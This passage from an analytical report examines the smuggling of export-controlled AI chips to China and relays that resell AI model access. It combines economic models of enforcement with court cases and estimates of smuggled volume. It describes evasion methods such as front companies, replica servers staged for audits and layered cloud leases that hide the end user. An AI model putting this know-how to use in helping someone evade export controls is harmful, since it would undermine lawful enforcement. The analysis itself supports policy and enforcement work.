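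Their comparison between bans and taxes is more relevant. A legal but taxed supply limits what smugglers can charge, because buyers will not pay more for contraband than for the taxed product. The H200 chips that BIS may now license for China are close to this arrangement, since they incur a 25 percent tariff when they pass through the United States. If the chips in the example cost $50 million before the tariff and the buyer pays all of it, the lawful price is $62.5 million. Smuggling then becomes unprofitable at a detection rate of 20 percent without a fine, or 11 percent with a $50 million fine, compared with 51 and 35 percent when the chips resold for $103 million. This works only for buyers who can get a licence, and only until the permitted quantity runs out. It also requires selling China the chips, which a government that wants to keep them out altogether will not accept.

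Relays sell access below the official price. This is consistent with the model, because stolen cards, free credits and shared subscriptions can make C far lower for a relay operator than for a lawful reseller. Enforcement can still raise the operator's costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a relay account costs $20 and brings in $6 a day after other expenses. If the provider closes 5 percent of such accounts each day, the average account lasts 20 days and replacements cost $1 a day per account. If the provider closes 20 percent, replacements cost $4 a day, and at 30 percent the relay only breaks even. If stricter identity checks raise the price of an account to $60, the break-even closure rate falls to 10 percent. For any relay that has to buy its accounts, the replacement cost is the price of an account multiplied by the rate of closure, so identity checks and closures reinforce each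 other.

### Trade without courts

A relay customer who pays in advance and gets nothing will find it hard to sue. The same is true of a smuggler whose partner keeps the chips. Yet people trade under such conditions, and economists usually explain this by the value of future business. Suppose an honest seller earns a margin m in each period, while a cheat makes a one-off gain G and then loses all his customers. Honesty pays if

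m/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

Here δ is the weight the seller gives to next period's income. It combines his patience with his chance of still being in business.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a seller earns a margin of 10 a month from honest trade and could gain 40 by cheating and disappearing. Let δ be the weight he gives next month's income after discounting it and allowing for the chance that he is closed down first. If δ is 0.9, honest trade is worth 100, so he has no reason to cheat. If δ is 0.6, honest trade is worth only 25, so he cheats. The two options are worth the same when δ is 0.75. A seller who discounts next month's income by 2 percent would reach that point when his monthly chance of closure rises to about 23 percent.

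Closures can thus make sellers less honest without ending the trade. But sellers who survive a crackdown may be able to charge more, which would strengthen their incentive to be honest. At δ = 0.6, a margin of 16 would be enough to make honesty worthwhile again.

The effect of enforcement on cheating depends on whether the seller keeps his reputation. If Anthropic closes an account in a relay's pool, the operator has to buy a new one, but his customers still know him and he still wants to keep them. If the police close the relay, he loses his reputation too. Frequent police closures would therefore encourage cheating more than account bans would, unless the bans become so expensive that operators expect to go out of business anyway.

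A seller who can easily start again under another name also has less reason to be honest. In the example with δ = 0.9, he gains more by cheating if a fresh start is worth more than 60 to him. Customers can protect themselves by paying only small amounts in advance, which reduces G. If G is below 10, the seller has no reason to run off with the money even if he expects to close tomorrow.

These examples assume that customers find out who has cheated. The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century merchants who did business over long distances through agents. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that they deterred cheating by forming a coalition whose members all refused to deal with an agent who had cheated any one of them.

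*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how traders' honesty depends on what they know about one another's past. Two honest traders earn 1 each. If only one cheats, he earns more than 1 and his victim makes a loss. If both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade, neither earns anything. The paper proves that even traders who never meet the same partner twice can stay honest, provided that each knows how his partner behaved in his last trade and that δ, the weight traders give to future earnings, is high enough. If nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, everyone cheats every time.

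A record-keeper can solve this problem without police. Milgrom and colleagues based their model on the private judges at the Champagne fairs, the trade fairs of medieval France. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner has one, there is no honest trade. A trader who checked and is then cheated can complain to the judge, who may award damages. Nobody forces the cheat to pay, but if he doesn't, the judgment stays on his record and he loses all his future trade.

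The arrangement can survive even when it is expensive to run. In one example, cheating brings in seven times as much as an honest deal. Each inquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages are lost in the transfer. Honesty is still at least as profitable as cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9. At δ = 0.9, the trader expects future profits of (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6 times the profit from an honest deal, which equals the extra gain from cheating.

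Avinash Dixit's book *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004) extends this reasoning to people who sell information or enforcement for profit. In an illegal market, an escrow service or a trading forum's administrator might serve as the judge. If so, removing that record-keeper could harm the trade more than removing a single seller, because buyers would no longer know which sellers to trust.

Historians disagree about whether medieval merchants enforced contracts without courts. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that the Maghribi traders used the formal legal system, and that none of the cases cited as evidence of a coalition shows that one existed. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped informally. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the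 legal system played only a marginal part in controlling agents abroad. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the private-enforcement account of both the Maghribi traders and the Champagne fairs.

The mathematics does not depend on the history, but the dispute affects how well illegal markets should be expected to work. If merchants' reputations mattered only because courts backed them, trade without courts should be more fragile than the model implies. Chip dealers may have an advantage here because Chinese law does not forbid the resale of smuggled chips, so a buyer in Shenzhen might be able to sue a dishonest local dealer. The customer of an unregistered relay is in a weaker position.

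### When buyers cannot judge quality

Cheating is easier when the customer doesn't notice it. A company that buys a server can test it before paying, but a relay customer can rarely tell from a single answer which model wrote it.

In 1970, George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad. They will pay only the price of an average car, which may be too low for the owners of good ones. When those owners withdraw their cars, average quality falls, and the price falls with it.

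The same could happen to relays. Suppose genuine access is worth 10 to a customer and costs 6 to supply, while access to a substitute model is worth 2 and costs 1. If 60 percent of relays are genuine, customers who can't tell the difference will pay up to 6.8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2), which is enough to cover honest operators' costs. If only 40 percent are genuine, customers will pay no more than 5.2, so the honest operators leave and only substitutes remain, at a price of 2 or less. In this invented example, honest operators can cover their costs only if at least half of relays are genuine.

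A crackdown that shortens the life of relays could push a market past that point by giving more operators a reason to cheat. The numbers of relays and requests might change little, while much less of the forbidden model reached customers. A company that wants to keep competitors from using its model could count that as a success. The crackdown would be less successful against a dangerous user, who can try several relays and keep the one that works.

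Repeat business and independent testing both limit the harm from operators substituting weaker models. Customers who run the same difficult programming tasks every day will probably notice a much weaker model. They are less likely to notice if the operator substitutes it only on easy requests.

### Making intermediaries responsible

When smugglers are out of reach or have nothing to lose, a government can turn to the firms whose help they need. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main authors nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He set four conditions:

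- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the people who commit it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
- The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Chip distributors meet the first condition fairly clearly, since their customers may be shell companies run from China. They probably also meet the second, because they earn money on every sale. Suppose a distributor earns $6 million on a $120 million order. If it knowingly supplies a smuggler and could face the maximum civil penalty of $240 million, the expected penalty exceeds its profit once the chance of detection is above 2.5 percent. A shell company could ignore the same penalty. Gatekeeper liability is attractive mainly because a modest chance of detection can deter a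 firm that has assets and wants to stay in business.

The third condition is harder to meet. A distributor with 1,000 customers, 10 of them smugglers, would spend $2 million on checks at $2,000 per customer. If the checks caught six smugglers, the cost would be about $333,000 for each one. But if five of those six then bought from a distributor that does not check, the $2 million would have stopped only one. Liability therefore needs to cover most of the suppliers that a smuggler could turn to, which is a reason to extend it through several layers of resellers.

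Checks also flag some honest customers by mistake. If they flag 5 percent of the 990 in this example, the distributor will turn away about 50 honest customers to catch six smugglers. A firm that faces a heavy penalty for one bad sale, but loses only its usual profit when it refuses a good one, will refuse too many people. In an extreme case, Anthropic shut off two models for all its customers in June 2026.

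The cost of a check also matters more for cheap goods. A $50,000 data centre inspection would add 0.04 percent to the cost of a $120 million order. A $2 identity check would add 10 percent to the first month of a $20 subscription, and an Indonesian with genuine papers could pass the check for a stranger. Gatekeeper liability therefore suits chips and large cloud contracts better than individual model accounts. For small accounts, a provider may do better to monitor how customers use the service after they sign up, since software can do much of that work.

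Liability can be more or less strict. The law could hold a firm liable only if it knew about the smuggling, but that rewards the firm for not asking questions. At the other extreme, the law could punish the firm for any diversion by a customer, however careful the firm had been, which encourages it to turn away anyone who looks unusual.

A third option is a duty to report suspicions. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report suspected wrongdoing by their clients to regulators but would not have to do anything more to stop it. This duty would add to existing liability, and according to the post, such schemes are hard to justify and calibrate.

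Current US rules do not require distributors to report diversions, so a reporting duty would give BIS information that it now has to find for itself. It could also overwhelm investigators with reports, because a firm that can be punished for missing a case but not for filing a needless report will report almost everything.

### Predictions about price, quality and concentration

More effective enforcement against chip smuggling should widen the gap between smuggled and lawful prices. A sudden rise in Chinese demand would also widen it, so a wider gap alone does not prove that enforcement has improved. The number of smuggled chips should help distinguish the two causes, because it would rise with demand and fall with better enforcement.

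Prices for model access are harder to interpret. A relay's price can rise several times over and still be below the official price, so account bans may be having an effect even when access is cheap. Quality may also change while the price stays the same. If a relay still charges $1 for a unit of use but answers half of the requests with a worthless substitute, a unit of genuine access now costs $2.

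Quality should suffer most when closures destroy sellers' reputations, and relays should be more vulnerable to this than chip dealers. Customers would respond by paying less in advance, testing the service or moving to sellers their friends recommend. If model substitution is as common among long-running relays as among new ones, fear of closure is probably not its main cause.

Enforcement also changes who is in the business. Becker and colleagues note that when the United States banned alcohol, most lawful producers left and people better at evading or bribing the police took over. They expect suppliers of any illegal good to need skill at avoiding detection and enforcing agreements without courts. They also argue that enforcement raises the price most when it targets small, new and financially weak suppliers, because these suppliers are the closest to giving up. Pursuing large, efficient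 smugglers may reduce their profits without changing the price much.

Chip smuggling should become more concentrated among large smugglers as enforcement tightens. A convincing front with a website, an office and rented data-centre space might cost $1 million, which is 10 percent of a $10 million order but less than 1 percent of a $120 million one. Large smugglers can also afford to lose a shipment. But large orders are easier to notice, and one informer can bring down the whole business.

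Theory predicts many small relays, because opening one takes little capital and the risk from the Chinese authorities grows with size. The merchants who supply relays with accounts need more skill, and stricter identity checks should drive out the less capable ones, leaving fewer merchants. If many relays do depend on a few merchants, a model provider could disrupt a large part of the trade by learning to recognise the accounts that one merchant creates. If the relays instead have hundreds of independent sources, the provider will have to keep closing accounts one at a time.

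## Chip diversion in court records, investigations and estimates

### The Supermicro case

The largest criminal case over smuggled AI chips concerns servers made by Supermicro. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro noted the same day that it is not a defendant (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

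The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang got a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them and ship them to China. They say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025.

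That figure is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, some of which may never have gone to China. Prosecutors give a value for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. They also allege that Company-1 had no room to store or use the servers it was buying and that most of them ended up in China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that China received between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth.

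As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of working to remove the holds, and Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data-centre space. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers, some of which were on display again when the Commerce Department inspected in December.

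The compliance staff were asking the right question, since BIS lists a data centre too small for the order as a warning sign. But the people accused of smuggling were senior enough to influence the answer, and they or their customer supplied most of the evidence. The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcement what first led investigators to Company-1, but surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the December inspection.

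Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury's demand for company documents. Chang, the third defendant, is a fugitive. By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that a conspiracy existed and that he joined it, but his plea does not prove Liaw's part in it or establish how many servers reached China.

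In August 2026, Supermicro's independent directors reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. An earlier company inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors allege that the smuggling was already under way at the time.

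Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people over smuggled B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips. It also reports that Company-1 was a Thai corporation and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving banned hardware.

### Operation Gatekeeper and orders that failed

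In another case, Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston-area buyer whose shipment BIS agents detained in Atlanta, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The investigation was called Operation Gatekeeper.

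Far less than $160 million worth of chips reached China. Prosecutors put arrivals at about $50 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and Hsu had paid his supplier only $53 million, so much of the $160 million was for orders he never completed. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts 1,776 chips that probably arrived, or about $28,000 per chip.

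Hao Global was a poor front for smuggling chips. Hsu had founded it in 2014 and left it inactive for ten years. It operated from a vacant office suite and had "virtually no assets or resources", according to the US attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). More than $50 million to pay for the chips came by wire from China. A supplier in North Carolina sold to it anyway. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, but smugglers can sign such statements too.

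The scheme began to fail in February 2025 with the detention in Atlanta, which involved 32 chips. In May an undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors have charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the network. Neither had been convicted when the government announced the case. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

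Some smugglers fail earlier, when they try to buy. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men whom prosecutors accuse of naming false buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled chips. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the order. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, but that deal also failed. Authorities arrested the men in March 2026 based on a complaint that quotes their text messages.

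Prosecutors say a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, got 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200 chips and the other of ten supercomputers containing H100s.

Supplier checks and seizures can therefore work, at least against small groups. But the three men may have lost little from the failed purchases, and a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another. By November 17, 2026, prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026).

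### Megaspeed

The joint statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities had been investigating since 2024. The two departments promised to act on any crime they found but announced no charges.

Megaspeed started as the Singapore unit of a Chinese video game company. New owners bought and renamed it in 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The new owners told Nvidia that Alibaba would be a main customer. In November 2023 Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority in buying new chips.

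Bloomberg found that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Some of these could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not count, and the two counts may not refer to the same date. Epoch's range for the number of chips that went to China is zero to 50,000.

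According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. However, the Journal reported that some of Megaspeed's servers had gone to a Shanghai company, Century Litong, in violation of US law. The UA.News summary does not give the number of servers.

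The Commerce Department says its own monitoring for possible diversion first drew attention to Megaspeed. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

Singapore had opened a separate investigation in February 2025 because the buyers might have lied about where servers were going. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police needed to prove a false declaration under local law. Both countries had been investigating the company for months by the June inspection, but Singapore's government says it learned of the American interest only that day (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026).

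That was difficult because the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. Police needed records from other countries to show that the servers had then gone elsewhere. They repeatedly asked US authorities to help get information from Supermicro and say they received little. Supermicro says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

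In February 2026 Singapore's police decided they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

Nvidia's "no sell" list may not have stopped supplies to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. If so, the department allowed sales to a company it was investigating. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI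 Chip Controls Tighten* quotes Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint on November 15, 2026, that the department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

Nvidia found that none of the chips in question were diverted. Because Nvidia sold the chips, someone with no stake in the result needs to confirm that finding.

Also on November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that one of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had business ties to Megaspeed. The listing, which came 17 months after the inspection, makes it much harder for these firms to get new American chips and spare parts, but it can't recover any chips that have already left.

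Megaspeed's Singapore office was locked and empty when reporters visited, and neighbours had seen nobody there for months, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. Malaysia is investigating Speedmatrix, and its customs service intercepted at least five illicit chip shipments in 2026. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to take a full inventory of its chips. The inventory could show how many of the 50,000 chips are missing if somebody independent matches the serial numbers to import records.

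### How much of this is proven

Epoch has compiled the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and converted the chip counts into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case count as 141,000 H100-equivalents because about half of them are B200s, a newer and faster model. All the cases together total about 282,000.

| Case | H100-equivalents alleged or missing | Share of total | Status in late November 2026 |
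|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 50% | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% | Under investigation, no charges announced |
| Li Ming, Singapore | 5,600 | 2% | Charged with fraud, on bail |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 0.6% | Company and owner pleaded guilty |

The best-proven case in the table is also the smallest. Nearly 90% of the total depends on two cases in which courts have not yet established how many chips reached China. The cases may be connected, because the Wall Street Journal reports that Li Ming helped run Megaspeed, although Singapore's charges against him do not mention the company.

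The concentration fits the economic prediction that large smugglers will come to dominate. But large schemes are more likely to attract investigators and reporters, so a list of known cases would look concentrated even if small dealers handled much of the trade.

### The market inside China

Reporters have found many of those small dealers. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell such chips and spoke to 11. Many sellers could get dozens of chips a month. One told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

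Counts like these can be too high or too low. Several shops may offer the same servers from one wholesaler, and some may advertise chips they don't have. The counts also miss brokers who find customers privately and companies that run their own smuggling operations.

The largest deals went through brokers. One who called himself William arranged the 2,400-chip Malaysian order described earlier, which was big enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia. Another, known as Mike, handled 4,800 chips that had cost about $180 million and resold for $230 million, a 28 percent mark-up. The $103 million deal in the earlier break-even example, attributed to a trader named Leslie Zhou, involved about 2,000 chips and a 106 percent mark-up. Without a fine, Mike's deal would lose money on average if the chance of confiscation exceeded 22 percent, less than half the threshold for Zhou's.

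Epoch suggests resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That is well above what Grunewald and Fist found, and Mike's deal falls between the two. Prices probably vary with the chip, the date and how urgently the buyer needs it, so a few reported deals aren't enough to establish a normal mark-up.

Sales of banned AI chips in China rose sharply in 2025. In April the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips reached China between then and July, with the B200 the most sought-after model. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

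Legal sales had been much larger. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. The increase in smuggling therefore replaced only part of the legal supply that Chinese buyers had lost.

Supermicro machines were popular in this market, and the $510 million worth of servers in the indictment allegedly went to China during the same months. Some servers may therefore appear in both the indictment and the Financial Times report, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

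### What trade records add

Government and trade records provide evidence independent of prosecutors and of what dealers tell reporters. In a study published in September, C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

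The total is about half of one percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. It is small partly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. This method would miss chips that a smuggler labels as ordinary computer parts, as Hsu did. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

The study is more useful for showing routes and buyers. BIS did not add India to its licensing rules in November 2026, so smugglers shut out of Malaysia might use it more. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips would not much help a company train a large model, but these are the kind of buyers the US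 government most wants to exclude.

C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies and concluded that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Nvidia has said Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Both statements can be true if the ties are indirect.

### How Epoch estimates the hidden part

Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It used two models, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other of sales inside China. It ran each model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of possible totals.

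The diversion model starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations. It reduces that figure to allow for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that never reached China, then divides the remainder by the detection rate to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters enormously. Suppose that 140,000 H100-equivalents, about half of those in the allegations, really did arrive. The total would then be:

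| Detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 175,000 |
| 25% | 560,000 |
| 10% | 1,400,000 |

Epoch's median is about 25 percent. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, but a note on the same page gives an upper bound of 60 percent. The total in this example would be 175,000 at 80 percent and 233,000 at 60 percent. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate, because both versions have almost the same median.

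Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip diversion. Epoch drew on research that put the rate at 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. That is reasonable for a scheme with years of invoices, but less so for a dealer who moves a few servers and keeps no records.

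The detection rate probably varies with the size of the scheme. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators discover half of the chips in large schemes and 5 percent of those that small dealers move. If 130,000 of the 140,000 known arrivals came from large schemes and 10,000 from small dealers, the true total would be 260,000 plus 200,000, or 460,000. Small dealers would then account for 7 percent of the known arrivals but 43 percent of the true total.

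Detection also takes time. Epoch notes a long gap between a hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public charges, and other investigations may still be secret. New cases don't necessarily mean that Epoch's total is too low, because it already includes an allowance for smuggling that was not publicly known by April 2026.

The calculation also magnifies errors about individual cases. If the 140,000 arrivals include 55,000 H100-equivalents from Megaspeed, and all the missing chips turn up in its inventory, known arrivals fall to 85,000. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the estimated total drops from 560,000 to 340,000.

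The resale model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It then adds the chips that buyers obtain outside the visible market, which Epoch estimates at about 18 percent of the total. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000, which implies a total of about 146,000. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers. Its range for annual sales per seller is far wider, from 204 to 12,000 chips, and creates more of the uncertainty. The model's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

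Epoch gives more weight to the diversion model, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale model's median of 700,000 than to the diversion model's. This is because Epoch averages random draws from the two models, and both sometimes produce very high totals. Suppose each model produced 300, 500 or 1,500 with equal probability. Each model's median would be 500, but the average of one independent draw from each would have a median of 900, because a single high draw pulls the average up.

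Averaging also makes the interval narrower. In the example, each model produces 1,500 a third of the time, but the average reaches 1,500 only when both do, which happens one time in nine. The narrower interval is justified if the models' errors are unrelated, but if both overestimate the trade for the same reason, such as exaggerated press reports, the combined interval is too narrow.

### Why similar estimates prove little

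Two earlier estimates came out somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their 90 percent interval ran from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that figure as the starting point for an estimate for 2025. Epoch combined the two for comparison with its own:

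| Median estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips smuggled in both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch assumes more of the chips were newer models. It cites the B200s in the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report as evidence.

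The three estimates fall within one another's intervals, but they share important inputs. Epoch's resale model takes its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its assumptions about sales per seller from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total. If the typical seller moved half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three estimates would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

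Epoch's diversion model provides a better check because it starts from indictments and investigations instead of a count of sellers. Its median of 530,000 is fairly close to the resale model's 700,000, but the intervals are so wide that the two estimates were almost bound to overlap. With a detection rate of 50 percent, the diversion model's median would have been roughly half as large and still inside the resale model's interval. The comparison makes a total of 20,000 or 10 million hard to believe, but it can't show whether the true figure is nearer 300,000 or a million.

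### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that smugglers can easily get around the ban. A spokesperson told Gerut that the enforcement mechanisms are "rigorous and effective" and that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because the company does not service or support diverted systems.

The Hao Global plea agreement treats 1,776 H100s as having reached China, which on Epoch's figures is less than 0.01 percent of the world's AI compute. Public allegations cover far more chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. If all of them arrived, they would equal about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggling on that scale would be a small part of Nvidia's worldwide business but would make a considerable difference to Chinese developers.

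The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Compliance checks stopped the orders for 750 and 500 servers, and agents broke up Hsu's operation within about seven months of his first purchases. But if the Supermicro indictment is accurate, Company-1 kept buying for more than a year despite holds and audits, and $510 million worth of its servers went to China within a few weeks. That does not seem like rigorous enforcement, even though prosecutors eventually brought charges.

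The lack of service should matter more as systems get larger. The buyer of an eight-chip server may be able to repair it with parts from another machine or hire a local technician. A rack that links 72 chips is harder to install and maintain without the manufacturer's help. Chinese buyers still spent more than $1 billion on banned chips in about three months of 2025, so they evidently expected the chips to work. Nvidia's spokesperson gave no failure rates for diverted machines, which would be the most direct evidence for the company's claim.

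## Rented computing power and the hidden end user

Nvidia does not service smuggled servers, but a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia avoids that problem. The machines stay in an ordinary data centre with the maker's support, and every shipping document may be accurate.

### How a lease hides the user

A company that needs a lot of computing power can lease all or part of a data centre for months or years. It can also rent from a cloud firm that rents the chips from someone else, which puts more companies between the user and the machines.

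Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou wants 1,000 H100s. A Malaysian company owns a data centre and 5,000 chips. It leases 4,000 of them to a cloud firm, which rents 1,000 to a reseller in Singapore, which passes them on to the laboratory. What each firm knows depends on its contracts, but a typical division would be this:

| Firm | Customer on paper | What it can observe | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
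| Chip maker | Server maker, then data-centre owner | Orders and delivery address | Who rents the chips |
| Data-centre owner | Cloud firm | Power use, volume of network traffic, faults | Whom the cloud firm serves |
| Cloud firm | Singapore reseller | Accounts, login addresses, which machines work together | Whom the reseller serves |
| Reseller | The laboratory or its front company | Payments, requests for help | Who owns the front company |

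The cloud firm is best placed to see how the chips are used. If 1,000 chips work together for weeks, somebody is probably training a model, but the activity does not reveal who will own it. A login from Hangzhou would suggest a user in China, but a laboratory there can hide its location by connecting through a server in Singapore. The cloud firm sees even less if it rents out "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer runs its own software. The reseller deals most directly with the laboratory, but it may lose the business if it discloses the laboratory's name.

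Inspecting the site would not help much either, because all the chips would be at the address in the paperwork and the users in Hangzhou would be connecting remotely.

### Documented rentals

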